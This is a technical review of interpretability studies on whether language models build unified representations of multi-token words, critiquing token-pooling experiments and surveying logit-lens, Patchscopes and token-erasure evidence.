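| Definitions, last token | 100.0 | 94.6 | 60.4 | 8.4 |

On definitions, the model keeps about 94% of its correct answers if the pooling happens a quarter of the way through the network. With mean pooling, seven of the eight models lose less than 9 points at 25% depth and less than 6 at 75%. The exception is Gemma-2B, which loses 16.2 points at 25% and 31.0 at 75%.

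On the synonym and hypernym tasks, by contrast, every model loses between 77 and 99% of its correct answers when mean pooling is applied at 25% depth. Aljaafari and colleagues attribute these sharp losses to a lack of redundant context. A model can often recover from damage to one word of a definition because the definition contains many others, but a synonym prompt contains only one word that matters.

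That explanation is plausible, but the test seems to have merged more than pieces of words. Word-level pooling changed Gemma-2B's answer for "voice" from "sound" to "noise". But "voice" is almost certainly a single token for Gemma, as are "is", "a", "type" and "of", so there were no word pieces to merge. The pooling must have joined the word to something else, most likely the quotation marks around it in the printed examples. Llama3-8B also lost 99.9% of its synonyms, so pooling must have altered practically every prompt, even though the model's large vocabulary contains most everyday English words whole. The results for synonyms and hypernyms may therefore partly reflect how a model processes a word fused with punctuation.

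Some of the lost answers were also close to the right one. When asked for a term meaning "remaining after all deductions", Llama3-8B answered "net" without pooling and "gain" with pooling at layer 4. Other changes were more serious. Qwen2.5-1.5B's word for something that lacks ornamentation changed from "plain" to "ornament" after pooling at layer 8, and its synonym for "journal" changed from "diary" to "di". Aljaafari and colleagues interpret "di" as a truncated word, but it could also be the first of two tokens spelling "diary", which their scoring would count as wrong. The accuracy drop measures how often the top answer changed, so it counts all these changes equally and doesn't show how much of the meaning survived.

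The pooling rule matters a great deal. Pooling by the maximum at 1% depth lowers Gemma-2B's score on definitions by 97.9 points, compared with 23.5 for the mean. Sum and mean usually give similar results, and at 100% depth their drops on definitions are identical to two decimals in seven of the eight models. This fits the observation above that the two differ only in length, since hardly any layers remain in which that difference could have an effect.

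Aljaafari and colleagues base their broadest claim on last-token pooling. Because it often did the most damage on definitions, they argue that researchers may rely too much on the last token to represent meaning. They accept that this works for some inputs, such as names and numbers, but say that it fails for general tasks that require composition. They report early losses of more than 90% "across models", but their tables support this only for Gemma-2B and the two Llama models, which lose 98 to 100 points at 1% depth. The GPT-2 and Qwen models lose 15 to 23 points, though pooling also merges a smaller share of the definition tokens for these models.

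On hypernyms, last-token pooling is often the gentler method in the later layers. The following losses are for pooling at 75% depth.

| Model | Mean | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 91.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-2, 774M | 29.9 | 5.6 |
| Gemma-2B | 80.1 | 27.7 |
| Llama3-3B | 24.5 | 40.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 24.4 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 78.0 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.7 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.5 | 9.4 |

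The smallest GPT-2 loses 1.9 points when the other vectors in each span are removed and 91.2 points when they are averaged in. At that depth, those vectors evidently contributed little, so the loss under mean pooling must come mostly from mixing them in, as in the toy example where an unrelated first token spoiled a readable last one. Llama 3 shows the opposite pattern, so the result does not hold for every model.

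### Results for phrases

Pooling whole phrases does much more damage. For Qwen2.5-3B on definitions, the losses in percentage points are as follows.

| Units and pooling rule | 1% depth | 25% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, mean | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Words, last token | 14.9 | 17.9 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| Phrases, mean | 94.4 | 89.9 | 74.7 | 62.2 |
| Phrases, last token | 89.2 | 88.2 | 39.9 | 2.4 |

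The other Qwen models and the two GPT-2 models also lose between 77 and 88 points on definitions with mean pooling at 25% depth. Aljaafari and colleagues left Gemma and Llama 3 out of the phrase-level tables for all three tasks because the models' performance collapsed. An early version of the preprint, which tested Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B, described both as "completely broken" by phrase-level pooling.

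Mean pooling's loss of 62.2 points at 100% depth probably reflects damage to the finished prediction more than any failure to combine the words of the definition. By then the model has practically finished its work, and if it had only composed the definition late, pooling should no longer matter. The damage likely occurs at the end of the prompt. If the parser treats "is called a" as part of one phrase, mean pooling blends the vector at "a", from which the model predicts its answer, with the vectors at "is" and "called", which by this stage mostly serve to predict the words after them. Last-token pooling leaves the vector at "a" unchanged and loses only 2.4 points.

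The same explanation doesn't account for the losses at 25% depth, which are almost as large under last-token pooling as under the mean. At that depth, Qwen2.5-3B clearly cannot continue from one vector per phrase. But phrases at the parser's default level can be very long, and a definition may consist of just one or two of them. Few theories of how models combine words would predict that the model could represent an entire definition in one vector so early.

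### What Aljaafari and colleagues concluded

Aljaafari and colleagues expected that if a model gradually builds larger units from smaller ones, pooling would hurt its performance less with each layer. Instead, they found that performance fell sharply with pooling in the early and middle layers, then partly recovered and sometimes fell again. For instance, mean pooling lowers Gemma-2B's performance on definitions more at 75% depth than at 25%. They infer that models do not build meaning steadily from tokens to words to phrases. In their view, models keep processing the features of individual tokens well into the middle layers, or combine tokens in ways that don't follow grammatical units.

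They take the phrase-level losses as evidence that models lack a reliable, human-like hierarchy of syntactic units. They also conclude that information is fragmented, because max and last-token pooling can be so destructive. They ran three control variants to rule out that any comparable disturbance would have had the same effect. They also report that larger models are more sensitive to pooling. They propose as an explanation that training to predict the next token encourages models to delay combining tokens.

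Llama3-8B's results on definitions fit only part of this account. Its losses under mean pooling fall at every step, from 25.0 points to 1.8, so performance does not decline a second time. On this task, the model seems to treat words as units that can be pooled fairly safely from an early stage. The evidence for fragmentation comes mainly from the other two tasks, whole phrases, and the harsher pooling rules.

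### How the wording changed

Aljaafari and colleagues published several versions of the experiment between October 2024 and March 2026, and their conclusion became more cautious. The early preprint covered five models: three sizes of GPT-2, Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B. In it, they suggested that compositional representations of meaning, in the traditional sense, do not exist at any stage of a standard transformer. By May 2025 they had added the smaller Llama and the Qwen models, for a total of nine. In that revision, they wrote only that such representations "cannot be isolated" to any particular stage. Both abstracts contain the sentence beginning "No specific layer integrates tokens".

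The version presented at a 2026 Association for Computational Linguistics conference no longer contains this sentence. Aljaafari and colleagues instead describe composition as "not localised to specific layers but distributed across network depth". They also changed the title from one about the robustness of token compositionality to a question about where models compose meaning, which assumes that they do.

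The difference matters to a researcher who looks for a unified representation at the last token of "northeastern". If no such representation exists at any stage, the researcher won't find one. If composition is only distributed over many layers, the model may well end up with a complete representation at that token, even though the researcher can't name one layer that produced it. The published paper does not consistently make this weaker claim. In its conclusion, Aljaafari and colleagues still write that delayed integration prevents stable compositional representations from forming.

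New data explain little of the shift. The published paper adds last-token pooling and the control variants, and omits results for GPT-2 medium. But Llama3-8B's losses on definitions under sum, mean and maximum pooling are the same to two decimals in the early preprint and the published paper. Some averages did change. At 25% depth, Qwen2.5-3B's average loss on definitions rose from 12.1 points in the 2025 revision to 13.6 in the published paper because the average now includes last-token pooling. The model's losses under the three original pooling rules did not change.

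## Whether the pooling results show fragmentation

Aljaafari and colleagues softened their conclusion while most of their data stayed the same, so the disagreement is largely about what the data imply. To get from a loss of accuracy to fragmentation, they need three premises:

1. If a layer contained a stable representation of a word or phrase, pooling the unit's tokens there would preserve the model's performance.
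2. Pooling does not preserve performance.
3. The loss is not a side effect of the intervention.

If all of this holds for a layer, that layer contains no stable representation of the unit, and if it holds for every layer, the model never forms one. The reasoning is valid, but each premise is open to doubt.

### Whether a unified representation must survive pooling

The toy example with the concept reader showed that mean pooling can fail because of unrelated material at other positions. Aljaafari and colleagues expect the tokens of one unit to share much of their information, but averaging two tokens' vectors can destroy even information that both contain.

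Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, describe a tiny network that provides a counterexample, although they built it for another purpose. The network receives a vector $h$ with four entries and computes the score

$$
\begin{aligned}
s = {} & \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5) \\
& + \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5) \\
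& + \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).
\end{aligned}
$$

The network assigns an input to class A if its score is above zero. Two vectors normally occur for this class. The vector $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ scores 0.25 and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$ scores 0.5, so the network classifies both correctly. Their average is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$. All three terms of its score are zero, so the network does not assign it to class A.

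Suppose the two vectors are at the two tokens of one word, and class A is the word's meaning. Either vector alone is enough to identify that meaning, so the word is about as unified as it could be and last-token pooling would work, but mean pooling would still fail.

Aljaafari and colleagues could reply that they use a stricter definition of a stable representation. They say they are testing whether models treat constituents as "functionally stable units". If a representation counts as stable only when later layers can work from the pooled vector, their premise is true by definition. But a failed test would then show only that later layers can't work from the word's pooled vector, not that the word's information is spread over several tokens, as "fragmented" suggests.

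This objection applies less to last-token pooling, which doesn't mix other vectors into the last one. The large performance drops it caused in some models are therefore the paper's strongest evidence for fragmentation, provided that it deleted only parts of words.

### How much the pooling changed

The effect of pooling depends on the task. Mean pooling a quarter of the way through the network usually did little harm to performance on definitions but eliminated most correct answers on synonyms and hypernyms. If a layer had no stable representation of words, performance on definitions would probably suffer too. Aljaafari and colleagues attribute the difference to the redundant context in definitions.

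There is a simpler reason why the losses on definitions are small, which is that most definitions gave the procedure little to pool. Aljaafari and colleagues report by how much word-level pooling shortened the average prompt, in percent:

| Model | Definitions | Synonyms | Hypernyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 3 | 27 | 27 |
| GPT-2, 774M | 3 | 27 | 26 |
| Gemma-2B | 9 | 19 | 30 |
| Llama3-3B | 10 | 23 | 28 |
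| Llama3-8B | 10 | 21 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 | 9 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3 | 12 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | 12 | 19 |

The eight definition prompts printed in the paper average 12 words. At that length, a 3% reduction removes about 0.4 positions per prompt. Pooling removes at least one position from any prompt with a split word, so at least six in ten prompts would have contained no split word, and pooling would have left them unchanged. Eight prompts are a small sample, but even with an average of 20 tokens, pooling would have left at least four in ten unchanged.

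The accuracy drop averages over these unaffected prompts, so it understates the damage to the others. The larger GPT-2 loses 4.9 points on definitions under mean pooling at 25% depth. If pooling changed at most four prompts in ten, accuracy on those prompts fell by at least 12 points. The smallest GPT-2 loses 23.2 points under last-token pooling at the same depth, which under the same assumption would be a drop of more than 50 points on the affected prompts. The results on definitions are therefore weaker evidence of intact words than they appear.

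Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that the reduction rates explain only part of the losses. Their evidence is that GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-0.5B lose a lot of accuracy on synonyms and hypernyms despite low rates. This is true of Qwen, but GPT-2 small's rate of 27% is among the highest in the table. Its rate is low only for definitions, where its losses under mean pooling are also low.

The losses also depend on how well a model has learned the task. Aljaafari and colleagues trained each model on the three tasks for three passes through the data, apparently without pooling. At 1% depth, last-token pooling lowered GPT-2 small's score on hypernyms by 98.5 points before this training and by 16.0 after it. The training may have led the model to combine tokens earlier. It may also have made the right answers more robust to any disturbance, in which case the 98.5-point loss is weak evidence about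 composition.

### The three controls

Aljaafari and colleagues recognise that pooling may create vectors unlike any the model normally produces, and that this alone could lower accuracy. They tested three variants of word-level pooling to rule this out. Norm-preserved pooling rescales each pooled vector to the length of the originals. Random grouping merges tokens regardless of word boundaries. Broadcasting copies the pooled vector into every position of its span, so the sequence does not get shorter.

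The table shows the percentage of correct answers that survived, averaged over the four pooling rules.

| Model and depth | Ordinary pooling | Norm-preserved | Random grouping | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, 25% | 67.4 | 58.5 | 23.8 | 21.2 |
| Gemma-2B, 75% | 80.5 | 80.0 | 48.0 | 32.0 |
| Llama3-3B, 25% | 68.9 | 67.1 | 39.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama3-3B, 75% | 85.1 | 82.9 | 77.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-2, 774M, 25% | 92.3 | 95.0 | 37.0 | 9.7 |
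| GPT-2, 774M, 75% | 96.7 | 96.6 | 77.9 | 6.2 |

All of these results come from fine-tuned models on definitions, the setting in which ordinary pooling does the least damage. The case for fragmentation rests mainly on synonyms, hypernyms and whole phrases, which no control covers.

Norm-preserved pooling gives nearly the same results as ordinary pooling, except in Gemma-2B at 25% depth, where it is 8.9 points worse. Aljaafari and colleagues infer that changes in vector length do not drive the losses. This seems right, and is unsurprising because each block normalises its input. The control does not correct the pooled vector's direction, which could still be abnormal.

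Averaging over the pooling rules also hides large differences between them. For the fine-tuned Llama3-3B at 25% depth, the drop is 90.0 points with last-token pooling and between 5.8 and 13.4 points with the other three rules. The average of these four figures isn't close to any of them, and it doesn't show whether preserving the length helped under any particular rule.

Random grouping is 8 to 55 points worse than pooling by words. Aljaafari and colleagues take this to confirm that the losses reflect sensitivity to linguistic structure. The comparison shows that the choice of tokens matters, but it does not rule out side effects from pooling by words. Both procedures could create abnormal vectors, with random groups creating worse ones.

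If anything, the result suggests that models have partly integrated words by these layers. If a model treated the tokens of "northeastern" as four unrelated items, averaging them should disrupt it about as much as averaging any four tokens. Averaging within words is far less disruptive, but this could also be because a random group can damage several words at once.

The two procedures may also have merged different numbers of tokens. In the larger GPT-2, random grouping at 25% depth made 63% of the correct answers wrong, so it must have changed at least that share of the prompts. By the estimate above, pooling by words can have changed only about 40%. Unless the prompts were much longer than the printed ones, random grouping merged more tokens, which explains some of the gap.

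Broadcasting, which copies the pooled vector to every position of the span, does 46 to 91 points more damage than ordinary pooling, which shortens the sequence and includes the vector once. In GPT-2 at 75% depth, 96.7% of the correct answers remain correct after ordinary pooling, and 6.2% after broadcasting. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models rely on "fine-grained token-level features distributed across positions". But the loss of those features cannot explain the difference, because later layers receive only the pooled vector from the span in both procedures.

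Broadcasting also cannot have affected only split words. A single-token word spans one position, so copying its vector into that position changes nothing. If more than half of GPT-2's prompts contained no split word, more than half of its answers should have stayed the same.

The released code may pool again at each later layer. Its documentation describes the depth setting as the "layer from which to start applying grouping", and Aljaafari and colleagues write in their 2025 revision that pooling works progressively across layers. Repeating ordinary pooling would make little difference, because the spans have already shrunk to one position, but a broadcast sequence keeps its full length and could be pooled many times. However, repeated pooling would not change a prompt without split words. The broadcast variant most likely changes something else, for example by writing vectors to the wrong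 positions. If so, its results are not evidence about how models represent words.

### A start-of-text token in Llama and Gemma

On definitions, early last-token pooling makes Gemma-2B and the two Llama models lose nearly all their correct answers, while the GPT-2 and Qwen models lose less than a quarter of theirs. Aljaafari and colleagues suggest that architectures may distribute information differently across tokens, but the divide could also have a more mundane cause.

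The tokenizers for Llama 3 and Gemma normally add a start-of-text token before the input, but those for GPT-2 and Qwen normally do not. If the program that finds word boundaries attached this token to the first word, pooling would have merged the two in every prompt. Aljaafari and colleagues do not report whether it did, so what follows is an inference from their published figures.

The reduction rates fit this explanation well. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 have similar vocabularies. After the filter for single-token answers, 14,991 definitions remained for Llama and 14,927 for Qwen, and the numbers for the other two tasks are almost as close. The two tokenizers should therefore split about the same number of words, yet pooling shortened Llama's definitions by 10% and Qwen's by 3%. Gemma's vocabulary is larger still and should split fewer words than either, but its rate is 9%. (Aljaafari and colleagues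 assume that a larger vocabulary produces finer tokens, when it normally produces coarser ones.)

Merging one extra token would account for the difference. Take the prompt "cat is a type of", with a word of $n$ tokens in place of "cat". It has $n + 4$ tokens, and pooling removes $n - 1$ of them. With an additional start-of-text token that merges into the word, the prompt has $n + 5$ tokens and pooling removes $n$. The two reduction rates are

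$$\frac{n-1}{n+4} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{n}{n+5}.$$

Qwen's rate of 19% on hypernyms corresponds to an average of about 2.2 tokens per word. For that average, the second formula predicts a rate of 30%, and Llama's actual rate is 28%. The same calculation predicts 25% for synonyms, where the actual rate is 21 to 23%, and 10% for 12-word definitions, which is Llama's actual rate.

Losing the start-of-text token could do great damage. In many language models, when nothing in the text is relevant to an attention head, most of its weight goes to the first position, and the vector there becomes much longer than the others. Last-token pooling would delete this vector and keep only the first word's vector. The heads' weight would then shift to real words, which would disturb the computation throughout the prompt.

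With mean pooling, by contrast, the start-of-text vector would dominate the average because of its large norm. The heads could still use it, but the first word would practically disappear. A model can often do without the first word of a definition, but in a synonym or hypernym prompt that word is the only one that matters. This matches the results for Llama3-8B at 25% depth, where mean pooling lowers scores far more on synonyms than on definitions, while last-token pooling lowers them by over 90 points on both.

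If this explanation is right, the largest losses in the paper are unrelated to multi-token concepts. Some of the smaller losses in GPT-2 and Qwen might have the same cause. These models have no start-of-text token before the definition, so the definition's first token takes over that role. Tokenizers like theirs often split a word that has no space before it, and when the first word is split, last-token pooling deletes the vector at the first position.

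Another possible explanation for the GPT-2 and Qwen results is that the models still needed the earlier tokens of split words. At 25% depth, GPT-2 small loses 2.7 points with mean pooling and 23.2 with last-token pooling. Both methods shorten the sequence by the same amount, so the change in positions can't explain the difference, and something in the vectors that last-token pooling deletes mattered. If the same gap appeared for split words in the middle of a definition, it would be good evidence that their information is still dispersed across positions at that depth, but the published averages don't separate those words from the rest.

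### Words with nothing to merge

A merged start-of-text token could also explain why word-level pooling changed Gemma-2B's answer for "voice" and why Llama3-8B lost nearly all its synonyms. Quotation marks seemed the most likely cause of the "voice" result. Both results were puzzling because most of the words involved are probably single tokens, which pooling should leave unchanged.

A start-of-text token does not explain similar changes in Qwen. With pooling at layer 16, Qwen2.5-0.5B's synonym for "get" changed from "catch" to "break". The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B classified a hotel as a type of building without pooling and as a type of room with pooling at the same layer. "Get" and "hotel" are almost certainly single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary. But pooling would have merged each word with its quotation marks if the models received those marks, as the paper prints them, and the program defined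 a word as everything between two spaces.

The reduction rates make this doubtful. The prompt "'get' is a synonym of" has seven tokens if each quotation mark is a separate token, and merging both marks into the word would remove two of them, or 29%. This is close to the 27% for GPT-2, but GPT-2 could also reach 27% without quotation marks if its tokenizer split the average word into nearly three tokens. Qwen's reported rate on synonyms is only 9 to 12%.

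Qwen2.5-0.5B lost 91.2% of its correct synonyms under mean pooling at 25% depth, so pooling must have changed more than nine in ten prompts. But even a single merge removes 14% of the tokens in a seven-token prompt, so an average reduction of 9% would mean that at least a third of the prompts had no merges. The model's answers to those prompts should not have changed.

The two figures are consistent only if the prompts that Qwen answered correctly had split words far more often than the rest. That is unlikely, because models tend to do better with common words, which are usually single tokens. More probably, Aljaafari and colleagues calculated the reduction rates from a different version of the prompts, or their program altered the input in some way besides merging. They don't explain in the code's documentation how it treats punctuation. A list of the merged spans would resolve the discrepancy.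 Without one, the results on synonyms and hypernyms can't count as evidence about split words.

### Pooling the vector that produces the answer

With phrase-level pooling at the last layer, Qwen2.5-3B's performance drops far more under mean pooling than under last-token pooling. This is probably because the model produces the answer from the vector at the final "a" of "is called a", and the mean blends that vector with its neighbours.

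The same gap appears in the other models for which Aljaafari and colleagues report phrase-level results. The table gives the losses on definitions at 100% depth.

| Model | Mean | Sum | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 45.1 | 38.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-2, 774M | 24.2 | 24.8 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 26.8 | 19.5 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 | 56.6 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.2 | 58.1 | 2.4 |

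The figures for the mean and the sum give some evidence for this explanation. The two pooled vectors differ only in magnitude, and little more than one block remains at this depth. That block normalises vectors it reads from earlier positions, so the mean and the sum should affect the answer identically, as they nearly do with word-level pooling.

If pooling affects the answer vector itself, the vector's length does matter, because the final block's output changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. The two rules can then lead to different predictions. With phrase-level pooling, the predictions differ in all five models, which is hard to explain unless pooling has altered the vector at "a".

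The same blending probably contributes to the losses at earlier layers, by an amount that depends on the layer. In Qwen2.5-3B, mean pooling does 2 points more damage than last-token pooling at 25% depth, 35 more at 75% and 60 more at the last layer. The vector at "a" presumably contains little of the answer early on, so blending has less to destroy. The large early losses must have another cause, but Aljaafari and colleagues cannot use the late losses as evidence that phrases remain fragmented near the end of the network. Leaving the final words of the prompt out of the pooling would avoid the problem.

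### Vectors outside the normal range

Even a perfectly implemented pooling test would give later layers vectors they never receive in normal operation. Grant and colleagues examined how common this problem is in interpretability research by testing three popular interventions on language models: adding the average difference between two kinds of input, replacing a vector with a reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks vectors down into component features), and swapping a learned part of one vector for the corresponding part of another. In each case, the altered vectors were further from the model's natural vectors than different samples of natural vectors were from one another.

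One of Grant and colleagues' proofs bears on the maximum rule, although they did not study pooling. Suppose a model's natural vectors fill a disc of radius 1. The vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both lie on its edge. Taking the first entry from one and the second from the other gives $(1, 1)$, which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They prove that mixing entries in this way will eventually produce a vector outside the natural range for almost any shape; the exception is a box aligned with the axes.

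Element-wise maximum pooling mixes entries in this way, and $(1, 1)$ is also the maximum of the two vectors. Their mean, $(0.5, 0.5)$, stays inside the disc. This could be why the maximum is much more harmful than the mean in Gemma-2B, although Aljaafari and colleagues cite such damage as support for fragmentation. The mean could also do harm if the natural vectors formed a thin ring instead of a filled disc, because the mean of two of them would usually fall in the empty middle.

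Leaving the natural range is sometimes harmless. Grant and colleagues show that a change in a direction that later layers don't use has no effect on the output. Whether it is harmless also depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Grant and colleagues worry mainly about interventions that appear to succeed for the wrong reason. In the small network above, adding the average difference between the classes to a vector of class B gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. This scores 0.5 and so counts as class A, but the entire score comes from the third term, which is zero for every natural vector.

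Pooling results are therefore hard to interpret either way. The model may lose the answer because later layers cannot handle an unusual vector, even if the word was complete before pooling. It may also keep the answer because the unusual vector happens to produce it by some other route. So the good results for mean pooling on definitions do not prove that the model had unified its words by a quarter of the way through its layers.

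An altered vector can also cause problems that a particular test misses. In an extended version of their network, Grant and colleagues add a number that stands for context. With an altered vector, the network switches from the expected class to a different one when this number reaches 0.75, whereas with natural vectors it switches only at 1. An experiment that used only values below 0.75 would miss this difference. The pooling experiments are similarly narrow, since the model only has to give one word in response to one of three fixed prompts. A model that gives the right hypernym for a pooled word might still fail to spell that word or use it in a sentence.

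Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers measure how far an intervention moves vectors from their natural range and repeat the test in different contexts. On a small artificial task, they found that interventions that moved vectors further worked less well on new classes, and the distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. For pooling, researchers could compare each pooled vector with the vectors the model normally produces at the last tokens of words in the same layer. If the model lost the answer mainly on prompts with the most unusual pooled vectors, the losses would probably be due to the intervention itself. The case for fragmentation would be considerably stronger if pooled vectors well within the normal range did just as much damage.

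## What can be read from the last token of a word

Researchers can avoid the side effects of pooling by testing whether the vector at a word's last token identifies the word, without changing the model's computation. Kaplan and colleagues did this in three ways, mainly with Llama2-7B, and found similar trends in Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B.

### Words and nonwords

They first tested only whether the vector distinguishes real words from invented ones. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens from Project Gutenberg books and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens between words. Tokens kept their usual positions, so the "ing" of "directing" could only appear at the end of a nonword. A nearest-neighbour classifier then labelled each test item as a word or nonword from the four training items with the closest vectors.

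The classifier did little better than chance in the first layers of Llama2-7B. Its accuracy rose between layers 2 and 6, peaked at 89% in layer 13 and slipped after layer 20. The real words it rejected, such as "Unitarianism", were often rare, and the nonwords it accepted, such as "nonwith", looked like real words.

The classifier might have detected common token sequences rather than complete words. To check this, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test at the second-to-last token of words with three or more tokens, where accuracy reached only 61%. They conclude that the signal depends on the whole word being present. That is probably right, but the last token's vector also includes information from one more token, which makes a shuffled sequence easier to detect. A model can also represent a sequence as familiar without identifying the word.

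### Split and misspelled words

The second test checks whether the word can be identified from its last token. Kaplan and colleagues took words that Llama2-7B normally receives as one token and split them, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". The model has an embedding for "cats", so they could check whether the vector at "ts" comes to resemble it. They used the logit lens, which finds the token in the vocabulary whose vector best matches an internal vector. Researchers normally use the unembedding matrix to see which token the model is likely to predict next. Kaplan and colleagues used the input embeddings instead, because they wanted to identify the current word.

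In one experiment, words from Wikipedia articles were split into two to five tokens, and the model was given the preceding 100 tokens as context. The best match for the last token's vector was the original word in more than 80% of cases at the peak, around layer 15. The rate then fell, possibly because the vector was shifting towards the next token. In 93.2% of cases, the original word was the best match in at least one layer, so some words can be read only at layers other than the peak. Without the context, the rates were only slightly lower.

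Misspelled words were harder to identify. Swapping two letters of "development" gives "develpoment", which the tokenizer splits into `de`, `vel`, `p` and `oment`. With errors of this kind, the best match was the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases at the best layer, and in 66% of cases in at least one layer. These tokens don't spell the intended word, so the model must have done more than join them together.

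Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, took splitting to its limit and fed models their text one character at a time. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tokens the text would normally contain, and $\mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}$ is the set of all tokens among the five best matches at any position in layer $\ell$, their recovery score is

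$$R^{(\ell)} = \frac{|\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}|}{|\mathcal{T}|}.$$

The table gives their results on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with the recovery score from each model's best layer.

| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens | Change with single characters | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
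| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

All three models recover at least half of the tokens, which broadly confirms the earlier finding in newer models. But the share recovered doesn't predict how much accuracy a model loses. Qwen loses the least although it recovers barely half of its tokens, while Llama recovers a larger share and loses 36 points. Yang and colleagues think that recovery in the early layers matters more, because it correlates with smaller losses within a model family.

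The score is also lenient because it accepts a match among the top five at any position in the text, so it doesn't show that the word can be read from its last character. Yang and colleagues report that their main conclusions hold when they count only matches within a word's own characters. Longer tokens are harder to recover, particularly in Qwen, where the rate falls from 86% for two-character tokens to 39% for those with five or more characters.

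### Getting the model to repeat a word

The logit lens can't find "northeastern" in Llama2-7B because the vocabulary has no entry for it. For such naturally split words, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024), which inserts an internal vector into a different prompt so that the model expresses the vector's content in words.

To test "northeastern", the researcher runs the model on a text that contains the word and saves the vector at `astern` after, say, layer 6. The researcher then runs the model on the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", replacing the embedding for X with the saved vector. The test succeeds if the model continues by writing all four tokens of "northeastern". Only one vector passes from the first run to the second, so the model can't copy the word from its original tokens.

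The success rate in Llama2-7B rises steeply from about layer 3 or 4, reaches 64% with vectors from layers 5 to 7, then declines. For 77.4% of the words, the test succeeds with a vector from at least one layer. Kaplan and colleagues describe the words that a model can recover in this way as its inner lexicon, a store of words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary, and suggest that the remaining 22.6% may be missing from it.

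Patchscopes could also fail because it feeds the saved vector to the model's first layer, which normally receives embeddings. A vector from layer 20 may represent the word in a form that the first layers can't use. This could be why Patchscopes works best with vectors from layers 5 to 7 while the logit lens works best around layer 15, although the two tests used different words. The layer at which a word becomes readable depends partly on the method used to read it.

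A success may also mean either that the vector represents "northeastern" as a word or that it just stores a list of the four tokens for the model to write out. Running Patchscopes on nonwords would help distinguish these cases, but Kaplan and colleagues do not report such a test. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski's similar experiment with names favours the first interpretation, since Phi-2 could rarely reproduce random three-token sequences from one vector.

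The success rate also varies with the text. When Kaplan and colleagues looked for new vocabulary entries, Patchscopes recovered 73% of the split words from Wikipedia, 58% from biomedical abstracts and 16% from Arabic Wikipedia. The Arabic words were not rare, since each had to occur at least 50 times in the test set. Llama2-7B probably learned too little Arabic to recognise them, so the figures for English don't apply to every language.

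*Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to text in 14 languages, mainly with Qwen3-30B-A3B, and found that models often represent the beginning of a word before the whole word. For example, the tokenizer splits "Layla" into `L`, `ay` and `la`. The model could repeat "Lay" from the vector at `ay` in the first layer, and "Layla" from the vector at `la` in the fifth. Because the causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones, the word can only be completed at its last token, but some of the combining happens at earlier tokens.

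Mehta and colleagues used the recovered vectors as embeddings for new vocabulary entries. These embeddings worked poorly for languages that Qwen3 doesn't officially support, such as Amharic and Scottish Gaelic. They attribute this to weaker internal representations of words in those languages. The low success rate for Arabic in Llama2-7B is consistent with that explanation.

### Token erasure

A last-token vector could represent a word by storing each of its tokens separately. Feucht and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, using linear probes to predict the current token, each of the three tokens before it, and the next one. They trained the probes on about 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text.

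They then applied the probes to short factual statements such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica", keeping only those that the model could complete correctly. At most positions, the current and previous tokens remained readable well beyond the first layers, but at the last token of a multi-token subject, the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers. In "Star Wars", for instance, probes at `Wars` soon failed to identify either `Star` or `Wars`. The first and middle tokens of subjects showed no such drop, and when a subject had only one token, the token before it almost always remained readable. Feucht and colleagues call the effect token erasure and interpret it as a sign that the model is forming a representation of the whole name.

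The same pattern appeared at the last tokens of multi-token words in 500 Wikipedia articles. However, these words were identified by splitting the text at spaces, so unless punctuation was removed first, "George." counts as a two-token word whose last token is a full stop. The sample contains 80,606 last tokens of multi-token words in about 256,000 tokens of text, so some of them may well be punctuation marks. The result for names doesn't have this problem.

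#### The erasure score

Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score for finding the sequences that a model treats as units. For the vector at position $t$, let $P^{(\ell)}(t,i)$ be the probability that the layer-$\ell$ probe gives to the correct token at position $t+i$. The loss between layers 1 and 9 is

$$\delta(t,i) = P^{(1)}(t,i) - P^{(9)}(t,i).$$

A sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$ receives the score

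$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{1}{2n+1}\left(\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\;\sum_{i=-2}^{-1} s(t,i)\,\delta(t,i)\right),$$

where $s(t,i)$ is 1 if position $t+i$ lies inside the sequence and −1 if it lies before it. The score therefore rises when the model loses information about tokens inside the sequence, and falls when it loses information about the tokens before it.

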